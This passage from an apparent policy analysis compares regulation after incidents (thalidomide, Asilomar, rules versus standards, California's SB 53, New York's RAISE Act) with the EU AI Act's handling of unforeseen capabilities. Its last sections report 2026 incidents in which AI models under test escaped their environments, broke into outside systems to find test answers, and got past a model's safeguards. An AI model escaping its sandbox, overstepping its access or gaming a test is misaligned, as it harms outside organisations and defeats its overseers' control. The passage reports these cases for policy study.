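Other parts of the law did address problems in the thalidomide case. The American company that hoped to sell the drug had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely organised trials, and some 20,000 patients took them. The amendments gave the FDA control over such trials and required researchers, with some exceptions, to obtain patients' consent. They also ended the rule that let a new drug go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time. Kefauver's patent proposal did not survive, so the drug companies kept some influence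 even at the height of the alarm.

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's cost in 1973. Companies had introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments, and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier growth of the drug market to predict what would have happened without the law, and attributed essentially all of the decline to it. The drugs introduced afterwards also didn't seem more effective on average than the earlier ones. Peltzman concluded that the amendments cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

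Critics replied that new drugs were becoming rarer in other countries too. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had introduced milder controls. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, American regulation roughly halved the productivity of research, which is a large effect but much smaller than the full sixfold fall.

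Peltzman's measure of benefits is also doubtful, because it relied on what doctors and patients chose to buy, and the argument for the law was that they often could not tell which drugs worked. The amendments made the FDA re-examine drugs it had approved since 1938, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Counting new drugs gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a cure.

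The 1962 amendments were therefore a valuable reform with a substantial drawback, and the disaster that led to them was poor evidence of either. They also lend some support to Romano, since Congress did not know how much innovation it was giving up.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, where it would multiply. Nobody had been hurt, but some biologists feared that a modified gut bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

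About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how work could resume. They agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments and to match the precautions for the rest to their estimated risk. Ordinary experiments would need only standard laboratory practice, while riskier ones would need sealed facilities and bacteria weakened so that they could not survive outside the laboratory.

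The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. Scientists with NIH grants had to follow the guidelines, and companies could follow them voluntarily.

Researchers then tested the fears. In one set of experiments, they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and exposed mice to the bacteria. The viral DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines substantially from 1979, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments or reduced the precautions they required.

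This retreat was easier than the repair of Sarbanes-Oxley because the rules were conditions on grants, which the NIH could change without a vote in Congress. The NIH also had a standing advisory committee whose job was to revise the rules. The rules set different levels of containment, so officials could move one type of experiment down a level and leave the others alone. The government also paid for research on the risks, which gave the committee evidence to work from. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. If it had written the containment levels into a statute, scientists might have waited years for them to be relaxed.

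The main objection is that the scientists were judging the risks of their own work, and people who want to do an experiment may too easily find it safe. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The organisers had also left biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Biologists lobbied hard against the bills in Congress.

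A review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, allows a rough check on this objection. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and asked a board of local residents to examine them. After months of testimony the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977. The residents, who had no stake in the research, had reached nearly the same conclusion as the scientists. No known epidemic has come from such work in the decades since, which also suggests that relaxing the rules was sound, although the biologists could not have been sure of that at the time.

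Asilomar is an imperfect model for AI. The NIH could withhold money from any laboratory that broke its rules, whereas private companies build frontier models with their own funds and compete to release them first. A similar moratorium among AI developers would need someone to enforce it from the start.

### Overreacting on purpose

Coffee and Romano treat the excesses of crisis policy as a drawback. Maor, in *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis*, suggests that leaders sometimes deliberately choose a disproportionate response, and that it can succeed. In such cases they commit to doing whatever it takes to reach a goal, so as to overwhelm the people whose behaviour they want to change.

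The main examples are again financial. In the panic of 2008, central banks lent freely to banks whose collateral nobody could value reliably. Congress authorised $700 billion for the rescue within a month of the investment bank Lehman Brothers going bankrupt, and cut the sum to $475 billion once the panic was over. In 2012 Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. It helped that the promise was vague, because investors had no stated limit to bet against. The bank never had to use the bond-buying scheme it announced soon afterwards.

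These examples fit badly with Maor's definition of overreaction, which requires the costs to exceed the benefits. If Draghi's promise saved the euro at little cost, it was not an overreaction by that definition. Maor avoids this problem by including policies that officials merely perceive or present as disproportionate. It is simpler to say that an extreme commitment can be worthwhile when the danger consists of other people's expectations. Depositors run on a bank because they think others will, so a sufficiently dramatic promise can remove the danger, but it can't make a flaw in a hospital's software any less dangerous.

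A second motive is to reassure the public. According to *Disproportionate policy response*, governments increasingly have to do more than a problem warrants before distrustful voters will see their actions as sufficient. This may help a politician survive a crisis, but it may also reduce the pressure to find a measure that works.

Maor would call an overreaction deliberate only if there were evidence that officials saw the policy as disproportionate, set terms that made it very likely to be so, and debated the choice carefully. The public record does not show this for the hurried June directive against Anthropic. Kessler later remarked that companies now knew about the bureau's "tools", which suggests that officials came to appreciate the directive's deterrent effect, but not that they had planned it.

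### Preparing a proposal before the incident

If Coffee is right about timing and Romano about ignorance, it makes sense for legislators to do most of the thinking before an incident and use the public's attention afterward to pass the resulting law. Kefauver's staff had spent more than two years collecting evidence when the thalidomide story broke. Congress could act within three months because it was finishing an existing bill, and the requirement to prove effectiveness had already survived hostile questions.

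Having good ideas ready before a crisis is not enough, however. The British government had a plan for reforming insolvency law before the COVID-19 pandemic and rushed a version through Parliament in 2020. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* finds that the resulting Act departed from the plan in undesirable ways, and that the haste kept policymakers from working out how the new procedures should fit with the old ones. For AI, that work would include deciding how a power to suspend a model relates to export law and who could appeal against its use, two questions on which officials had to improvise in June 2026.

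The drafters also can't choose the incident. Kefauver was worried about drug prices and ineffective drugs, but his law passed because of birth defects. Similarly, a bill on AI-enabled hacking might be the only one ready when a model helps someone make a pathogen, and Congress might pass it anyway. Drafters should therefore test a bill against several very different incidents and remove whatever makes sense for only one. They should also decide beforehand which provisions they will give up, since opponents will still be bargaining when there are enough votes to pass it.

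## General principles and specific rules for frontier AI

Anyone who drafts an AI law before the next incident has to choose between broad duties and detailed rules, or combine them. The choice affects the cost of the law, how well developers can predict what it requires, and how well it applies to capabilities nobody expected.

### The costs of rules and standards

The usual economic comparison of rules and standards comes from Kaplow (1992), *Rules Versus Standards*. Kaplow defines a rule as a law whose content is set before people act, and a standard as one whose content is set afterwards, when a court or an official judges what they did. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to study the subject and settle the details in advance. Standards usually take more work to use, because people have to predict what the standard will require and an adjudicator then has to decide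 whether they met it.

Let *R* and *S* be the costs of writing a rule and a standard, and *r* and *s* the costs of applying each to one case. After *n* cases the rule has cost *R* + *nr* and the standard *S* + *ns*, so the rule is cheaper once

n > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose a detailed rule on model releases costs $10 million to write and $0.1 million to apply to each release, while a broad standard costs $1 million to write and $1 million to apply. Their total costs are equal after 10 releases. If developers release 20 covered models a year, the rule must stay valid for at least six months to be worth writing.

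That may be too long for a rule about frontier models. If officials had to rewrite the rule from scratch every three months, a year's four versions would cost $40 million and applying them another $2 million, twice the standard's $21 million. But if each of the three revisions after the first version cost only $3 million, the rule would also cost $21 million. An agency with permanent staff and the power to amend its own rules can therefore afford more detail than a legislature that has to pass a new bill each time.

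These sums cover only the cost of running the law. They leave out the harm when a rule misses a dangerous model or blocks a harmless one, which could well exceed a few million dollars. They also leave out the law's effect on behaviour, which Kaplow stresses. People are more likely to comply with a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard whose meaning becomes clear only after a model is released gives the developer less guidance beforehand.

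Kaplow's comparison also assumes that everyone knows how burdensome precautions are. In practice, a developer knows far better than a regulator how much a safeguard would slow its product down, and under a standard it can exaggerate the slowdown to win lenient treatment. Cases are also not independent, because once officials have decided one dispute, developers and other officials can use the decision as a guide. Later cases then take less work to resolve, but the first case has a large influence on what the standard means.

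### Principle-based regulation in Britain

Britain's Financial Services Authority, which regulated banks and insurers until 2013, was the best-known advocate of broadly worded rules. It had 11 Principles for Businesses, one of which required firms to treat their customers fairly. It also had a handbook of detailed rules several thousand pages long.

The case for the principles is clearest in an episode that traders called "Dr Evil". Five traders at Citigroup's London office built a program to place sell orders for European government bonds on many markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. At least one market closed and others were in disorder for days. The traders had broken no specific rule, since nobody had imagined the strategy. In June 2005 the FSA nevertheless fined Citigroup £4 million for failing to take due care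 and to manage its risks, and made it give up £9.96 million in profit. According to Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, the principles had made up for the limited foresight of the regulator's rulemakers.

A law on frontier AI needs that quality, but Black also identifies seven paradoxes in regulation based on principles, two of which concern language. A principle can make a law's purpose plain to a company's managers and still leave the company's lawyers unable to say what it must do. A statement of purpose can also hinder communication between a regulator and firms as well as help it.

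Principles let firms choose how to comply, but a firm that can't tell what the regulator will accept may act cautiously and copy other firms. Principles also give regulators flexibility, but regulators may still interpret them timidly, especially when politicians give them little support for tough action.

Principles also rely heavily on a firm's internal compliance staff, who may be too few or too weak. Research that Black cites found that compliance systems were the least developed part of financial institutions' internal controls. Principles can encourage an ethical culture, but they also require a firm to decide which risks of non-compliance deserve its attention, and this habit of calculation can stunt that culture. The last paradox is that principles can build trust between a regulator and a firm, but hardly work unless the two already trust each other.

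Anthropic and the US government had little trust in each other in June 2026, so a broad duty of safety would have required more interpretation without giving either side more reason to believe the other's interpretations.

Enforcement matters as much as trust. Black argues that if a regulator punishes every small breach, firms will demand precise instructions and the principles will turn into a rulebook. The usual advice is to negotiate first, then increase penalties step by step if a firm still does not comply. This approach need not be lenient. The FSA enforced the single principle of treating customers fairly by setting six goals and examining how firms designed, marketed and sold products, and how they dealt with customers afterwards.

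A regulator's practice can also differ from its written rules. In 2004, British Columbia passed a securities law based on principles but never brought it into force. The province's securities commission began to take a principles-based approach anyway, under the old detailed rules.

### What the 2008 financial crisis did to its reputation

Before the crisis, the FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to stop firms from selling people unsuitable products. It said principles would last longer in a changing market, be easier for managers and small firms to understand, and direct attention to the spirit of the law. London and New York were competing for financial business, and politicians in both cities praised the approach. After the crisis, many people saw it as light-touch regulation that had trusted banks to behave. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*,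 likens the FSA's response to a company's recall of a faulty product. The FSA dropped the name and presented itself as an "outcomes-focused" regulator.

The FSA kept its 11 principles, however, and hardly changed the character of its rulebook, but it did change its supervision. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, wanted supervisors to think ahead and to be "braver, intrusive and get involved". The FSA's successor still uses the principles, and in 2023 it added a twelfth, on good outcomes for retail customers.

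The crisis is therefore poor evidence that broad wording fails. Black notes that detailed rules did not do particularly well either. When a parliamentary committee condemned the FSA over Northern Rock, a British bank that suffered a run in 2007, it criticised the FSA's system for judging how much risk each bank posed. A more detailed rulebook would not have helped much if supervisors were paying too little attention to the bank. The British experience does suggest that a regulator with broad principles and weak supervision can look successful for years.

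### Choosing how specific each requirement should be

Schuett and colleagues apply this debate to frontier AI. They treat specificity as a separate choice for each requirement, since the same law may need an exact deadline for reporting an accident but only a general duty to prevent one.

The method has two steps. Policymakers first work out the maximum level of detail a requirement should have. A detailed rule makes sense if people understand the risk well and know what behaviour would reduce it. The need for legal certainty usually favours detail too. Detail is also useful when developers' interests conflict with the public's, because those developers will exploit a vague duty, although close oversight can also prevent this.

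Detailed rules can also invite evasion, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed. The company's diesel cars detected when they were being tested and cut their emissions only then, so they passed a precise official test while polluting far more on the road.

The second step is to decide who should write the details. A legislature, a regulator and a private standards body differ in expertise, incentives and how quickly they can revise a text. A regulator that fears blame for accidents may ignore the cost to innovation, while companies may dominate a standards body and write themselves an easy standard. Policymakers should also ask whether they could oversee the body they delegate to, and take back the power to write the rules if necessary.

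Schuett and colleagues try the method on nine practices from a 2023 British government paper: responsible capability scaling, model evaluations, information sharing, security for model weights, channels for reporting vulnerabilities, labels for AI-generated material, research on AI risks, monitoring for misuse, and controls on training data.

Under responsible capability scaling, a developer adopts an internal policy for increasingly capable models. In it, the developer lists the capabilities that would call for extra safeguards, commits to test for them, specifies those safeguards, and promises to pause if it cannot put them in place. Schuett and colleagues would keep any legal requirement for such a policy fairly abstract for now, because experts disagreed about which safeguards suit which capabilities, and attempts to set thresholds were at an early stage. Legislators, regulators and standards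 bodies did not know enough to write the policy themselves, since most of the expertise and the private data were inside the companies. A law could describe the policy's purpose and main parts, and regulators could then examine what each company wrote. Schuett and colleagues think legislation could be at least as specific as the voluntary commitments that 16 AI companies made in Seoul in 2024.

Model evaluations test what a model can do, and in red-teaming, people act as attackers to find its weaknesses. A broad law might require developers to assess dangerous abilities, while a detailed one might name the test protocol. When Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024, there was no established best practice for such tests. The first assessments of Mythos in 2026 support their caution. Some of the tests were so easy that they could not distinguish it from GPT-5.5, and a law that named those tests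 would have missed most of the difference between the two models. But a law could already be specific about some parts of this duty. It could require developers to test before release, give outside testers the version they intend to sell, and report any test on which the model came close to a perfect score.

Based on this analysis, governments should start mostly with broad principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers meet them, and urgently build up their own expertise. As practice matures, the law should probably become more detailed.

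Regulation has sometimes moved in the opposite direction. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements for power plants, which proved burdensome and had not prevented the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so from the 1990s they adopted a more principle-based approach. AI regulators, however, start with less expertise than the industry, whereas the nuclear regulators started with more because, as Schuett and colleagues point out, the US military had developed nuclear technology first.

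### The seven assumptions after the events of 2026

The recommendation to start with broad principles depends on seven assumptions, all of which were tested by the events of 2026. Its proponents accept that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

| Assumption | Evidence from 2026 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change fast | Britain's AI Security Institute shortened its estimate of how fast hacking ability doubles, and Mythos then exceeded the new trend | Yes |
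| Many safety practices are new | In June, companies and officials had no agreed scale for the severity of a safeguard bypass | Yes |
| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Anthropic trained a new classifier against the reported bypass in under three weeks | Mostly |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Anthropic judged the flaw in its own product minor and kept selling it | Yes, even if Anthropic was right |
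| Regulators lack expertise and information | Government testers in Britain and the US examined the models, but relied on developers for access | Only partly |
| Regulators can assess practices better than they can write detailed rules | US testers reportedly thought Fable's safeguards strong, yet the Commerce Department restricted the model | Unclear |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Anthropic survived the shutdown, and OpenAI delayed a launch | Yes, but at their users' expense |

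The assumption about regulators' expertise needs the most revision. The work of Britain's institute and of CAISI shows that governments can recruit people who understand these systems. But in June the US government lacked a procedure for turning the testers' findings into a decision. Hiring more specialists would not fix this if officials could still act without consulting them.

The assumption about incentives is also better supported than it was in 2024. Mengesha (2026) explains in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that speed brings a company customers and market share, while the benefits of preparing for an accident are spread across society. A clear commitment to stop at a certain point also limits what managers can do later and weakens their position in negotiations, so companies prefer to stay vague. Mengesha observes that the leading developers' policies contain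 triggers for stricter safeguards, but each applies only within one company and to one type of hazard. Anthropic has also said that it may lower its required safeguards if a competitor passes the same threshold without them. That may be reasonable for a single company, but it means the least careful developer can weaken everyone's safeguards.

These two assumptions conflict, because regulators who know little should avoid writing detailed rules, but developers with the wrong incentives should not choose the details either. Schuett and colleagues resolve the conflict with close oversight, which is sensible but requires the expertise they assume regulators lack. The order of the steps therefore matters. If a government passes a broad duty years before it builds a capable regulator, it will mostly have to accept developers' interpretation of that duty in the meantime.

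Mengesha also gives evidence against starting with principles that are too broad. In experiments based on climate policy, players put money into a common fund to prevent a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was needed or how bad the catastrophe would be, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. AI developers may behave similarly if nobody knows how much risk is too much. The comparison is loose, because AI developers are a few companies with lawyers and repeated dealings, and a law can punish those who do not contribute. But it suggests that a clear limit, even an imperfect one, may sometimes produce more caution than a wise principle that sets no clear limit.

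Legal uncertainty may also be hard on the hospitals and software firms that build on big developers' models, even if the developers themselves can pay for lawyers and withstand a few weeks' delay, as the seventh assumption states. OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 also fits Black's paradox about caution, because the company held back a product when no published standard required it to.

### California's SB 53

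California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) comes close to what Schuett and colleagues recommended. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks, what safeguards it uses, how it protects its model weights and how it would respond to an incident. It must follow the framework, review it every year and explain any significant change within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of its risk assessments. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of risks from models it uses internally.

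All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of the developer's annual revenue.

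The Act is therefore exact about deadlines and whom it covers, but leaves the safety measures to the companies. It sets no maximum score on a hacking test, and it gives no official the power to reject a weak framework or stop a release. This is what Black calls meta-regulation, in which a regulator concentrates on a firm's own systems of control. Black warns that a firm designs those systems to serve its own aims, above all profit, which do not always match the regulator's.

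A dispute over OpenAI soon showed the difficulty. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had broken the Act when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group said that OpenAI's published framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied any violation, saying that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and no penalty under the Act appears to have become public.

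Because the state can punish a company for breaking its own promises, companies have a reason to make few promises and word them vaguely. Publishing the frameworks limits this somewhat, since customers, journalists and rival developers can compare them and ask why one is weaker than the rest. But publicity is a weak substitute for an official who can require a stronger framework.

The Act's precise provisions also have gaps. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, models that evade their developer's control, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. This is much broader than the basis of the federal order of June 2026, which measures only hacking. But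 the clause on cyberattacks may not cover a person who uses a model as a hacking tool. Amazon's method of bypassing Fable's safeguards probably did not count as a critical safety incident either, because most categories of incident require that someone has already been harmed.

The computing threshold may also miss important models. Schuett and colleagues note that computation is only a proxy for ability, and ability is only a proxy for risk. From 2027, a California department will recommend updates to the Act's main definitions every year, but they will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

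### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was a broad standard in Kaplow's sense, and it would have let the state challenge a release even if the developer had fully followed its own policy.

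Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendments removed the ban and replaced much of the text with duties modelled on California's. The final Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

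The main addition is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee large developers, publish an annual report and have the power to make rules. If the office hires capable people, New York could begin with general duties and add detail as it learns, as Schuett and colleagues advise, without passing a new statute each time. But legislators removed the ban, the only provision that could have applied to a danger no developer had mentioned in its framework.

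Both Acts may face federal challenges. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court. The order itself can't repeal a state law, but a lawsuit could delay or narrow one.

### Why broad wording does not prevent case-driven decisions

A broad duty does not by itself prevent case-driven rules, even though its text mentions no particular incident. As with the Sherman Act, someone still has to decide case by case what the words mean. For frontier AI, officials will often do this just after an alarming event, so broad wording written in a calm year postpones the choice, possibly to a worse time.

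If New York's original ban had been a federal law on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick would have had a more suitable power than export control, one that did not depend on a user's nationality. He would still have had to decide whether Fable created an "unreasonable" risk. The statute did not specify whether to compare Fable with rival models, and neither did export law. He would have chosen within a day, and every other developer would then have studied his decision in one unusual case to learn what a general statute required.

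The FSA's action against Citigroup also rested on one strange case, but the process was better. The regulator took about ten months to decide and published its reasons. It had to show that the firm was at fault, and firms could appeal to an independent tribunal. These procedures, rather than the breadth of the principles, gave Citigroup a chance to correct mistakes and let other banks see how far the decision extended.

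Guidance written in advance can also help. Officials could publish examples of how they would apply a broad duty to a hacking tool, a model that helps design a pathogen and an agent that escapes its limits, and say whether they would compare each with products already available. In the invented figures above, suppose this guidance cost $3 million and halved the cost of each decision. The standard would then cost $14 million over 20 releases instead of $21 million, close to the $12 million for a detailed rule that lasted all year. Officials would need some freedom to depart from the examples when a model did something new. Having to explain in writing why none of the examples applied would at least make them think beyond the case at hand.

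## How the EU's AI law coped with capabilities it had not foreseen

The European Union began writing its AI Act in 2021, before most of the capabilities that now alarm governments existed, so the Act is a good test of making rules in advance. It has faced two surprises so far. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating the text, and in July 2026, just before the EU's enforcement powers began, two developers disclosed that AI agents had broken out of their test environments.

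### A law built around uses

The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published its draft of the AI law in April 2021. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) traces the law's structure to product safety law, with protections for fundamental rights added at the European Parliament's insistence. Product safety rules depend on what a product is for, so toys and lifts have to meet different requirements.

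The draft treated AI in the same way, sorting systems by "intended purpose", meaning the use the developer had in mind. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. It listed others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and rating people's creditworthiness. Developers of high-risk systems had to manage risks, check their training data and provide for human oversight. Chatbot developers mostly just had to let people know that they were talking to a machine.

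Regulating AI by its intended use works for a program that only ranks CVs. A general-purpose model can rank CVs, write poems and look for software flaws, and its developer may have no particular use in mind. If only intended uses count, the developer can avoid the high-risk duties by not intending any use on the high-risk list. The duties then fall on the small company that turns the model into a recruitment tool, even though that company never saw the training data and can't change it. Treating every possible use as intended would instead make the developer of a writing assistant meet the rules for courts, borders and schools. Neither approach deals with a danger like hacking skill, which is a property of the model and was not on the list of uses.

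General-purpose models were already known in 2021. OpenAI had been offering GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, to outside developers since June 2020.

### Changes before and after ChatGPT

The Council, where the governments of the member states negotiate, began working on how the Act should treat general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT's release. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, circulated a text that dealt with general-purpose AI mainly by exempting it. Responsibility would pass to whoever gave the system a regulated purpose. In May 2022 France, the next chair, instead proposed that developers meet many of the high-risk requirements if their systems might be put to high-risk uses. The member states' ambassadors approved a softer version on November 18, 2022, which left the Commission to work out later how those requirements would apply. OpenAI released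 ChatGPT 12 days later. Chun and colleagues write that the release caught European policymakers off guard and led to significant changes in the Act.

The Council had noticed the problem but still thought in terms of how AI would be used. The Parliament went further in its amendments, which it adopted in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28. The amendments gave developers of "foundation models" duties of their own, regardless of how the models were later used. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database.

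In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for such models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, and Chun and colleagues note that President Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source companies such as Mistral. The three governments' objection had some merit, since legal duties for models were untested, but a law limited to applications would have brought back the original gap.

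Negotiators reached a deal on December 9, 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's later threshold. According to Chun and colleagues, this figure was reportedly a compromise between the 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ that the Parliament and the Commission wanted. The governments that had wanted self-regulation got a code of practice, but it was backed by legal duties and fines. The Act entered into force in August 2024.

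So the framework of 2021 failed its first test, and the EU could fix it easily only because the bill had not yet passed. If the Act had passed in early 2022, legislators would have had to reopen it or stretch its list of high-risk uses to cover the new capabilities. ChatGPT created much of the momentum for the fix, as thalidomide had for Kefauver's drug bill. But not all of the fix was a response to ChatGPT, since the systemic-risk duties extend to weapons and hacking, which were not what had made the chatbot famous.

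### The parts meant to absorb surprise

Chun and colleagues call the Act "adaptive legislation", because its drafters left many details vague so that officials could fill them in as the technology changed. For example, the Act defines systemic risk in terms of "high-impact capabilities", a standard that rises as the most advanced models improve, much as the definition of frontier AI does.

The computing threshold only creates a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can also change the threshold or add other measures through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, already thought the criteria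 for systemic risk were set too high.

A developer in the systemic-risk group must test its model, including by simulating attacks on it, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. It must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. These duties are not limited to a list of hazards, so legislators don't have to amend them when a new danger appears. In 2024, the EU had already named the main worries of 2026 in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the law. Its examples include help with making chemical and biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models.

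Independent experts wrote the code of practice, which fills in the Act's details, after consulting hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups. The Commission published it in July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. Signing is voluntary but is a convenient way to show compliance. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Meta refused. Signatories must examine the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, and look for others. As Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, the code requires them to do this throughout a model's life and to continue developing it only if they judge the risks acceptable. But each developer largely defines "acceptable" for itself, a weakness that California's law also has.

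### The start of enforcement

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. When Anthropic unveiled Mythos in April 2026, the EU therefore had rules for models that are good at hacking but depended on companies' goodwill, such as Anthropic's offer to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. Agence Europe reported that about 40 of the 140 staff in the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, worked on AI safety. Asked about this capacity, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that complying with requests for information and for access to models would become mandatory in August.

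The European Commission can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and "cyber offence" among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address.

The EU has delayed much of the original plan. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to make the Act easier to apply, and the Parliament finished its first reading in June 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2026). One duty, to assess how high-risk uses affect fundamental rights, now applies from December 2, 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), 16 months later than first planned. The rules for general-purpose models, which negotiators added late, have come into force before many of the rules on uses that were the Act's original focus.

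### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They were looking for the answers to the test. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. MLex (2026) reported that another incident, involving OpenAI's models and a German website, came to light around the start of September.

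The Commission's first regulatory move under the Act was to send information requests to companies across the industry. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Such requests are preliminary and may lead to a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

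The AI Office then sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had handed over voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The European Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had done damage, and how the companies had changed their practices since. Uuk adds that it also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. On October 9 the Commission convened a special meeting of its 60-member Scientific Panel to discuss models that escape control.

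Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Publicly, the Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies.

### Whether the research exemption covers an escape

Virkkunen said in October that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Many lawyers doubt this because Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. The negotiators of December 2023 wanted to keep the law out of research, and an evaluation inside a laboratory seems to be the kind of work they meant to exempt.

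In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the exemption probably applies because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He adds that the duty to report serious incidents applies to developers of models already on the market. On this reading, OpenAI had no clear obligation to tell the AI Office that its model had attacked another company.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An unplanned escape doesn't fit this definition well, though one might argue that a test becomes a real-world test once the model reaches the internet.

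The Commission has suggested another route, telling MLex that a company's internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Pistillo had worked through the legal basis for this before the incidents became public. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". If a developer builds its own model into such a system, a recital treats the model as being on the market. Most internal uses involve such a system, since a model needs tools and permissions to do useful work. A company that gives an unreleased coding agent to its engineers in Dublin may therefore fall under the Act.

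| What the developer does with the model | Does the Act apply, on Pistillo's reading? |
|---|---|
| Trains or tests it before anyone puts it to use | Probably not |
| Builds and uses it solely for scientific research | No |
| Uses it in a system for the company's own work in the EU | Arguably yes |
| Releases it to customers in the EU | Yes |

This reading extends the Act to unreleased models that employees are using, but not to tests that take place before any use. To apply the Act to the summer's incidents, the Commission would have to show that the companies were already using the models internally, or persuade a court that the evaluation itself counted as use. It may also have to show a link to the EU. A test run by American staff on American servers is not obviously "own use in the Union", even if the model then breaks into a European computer.

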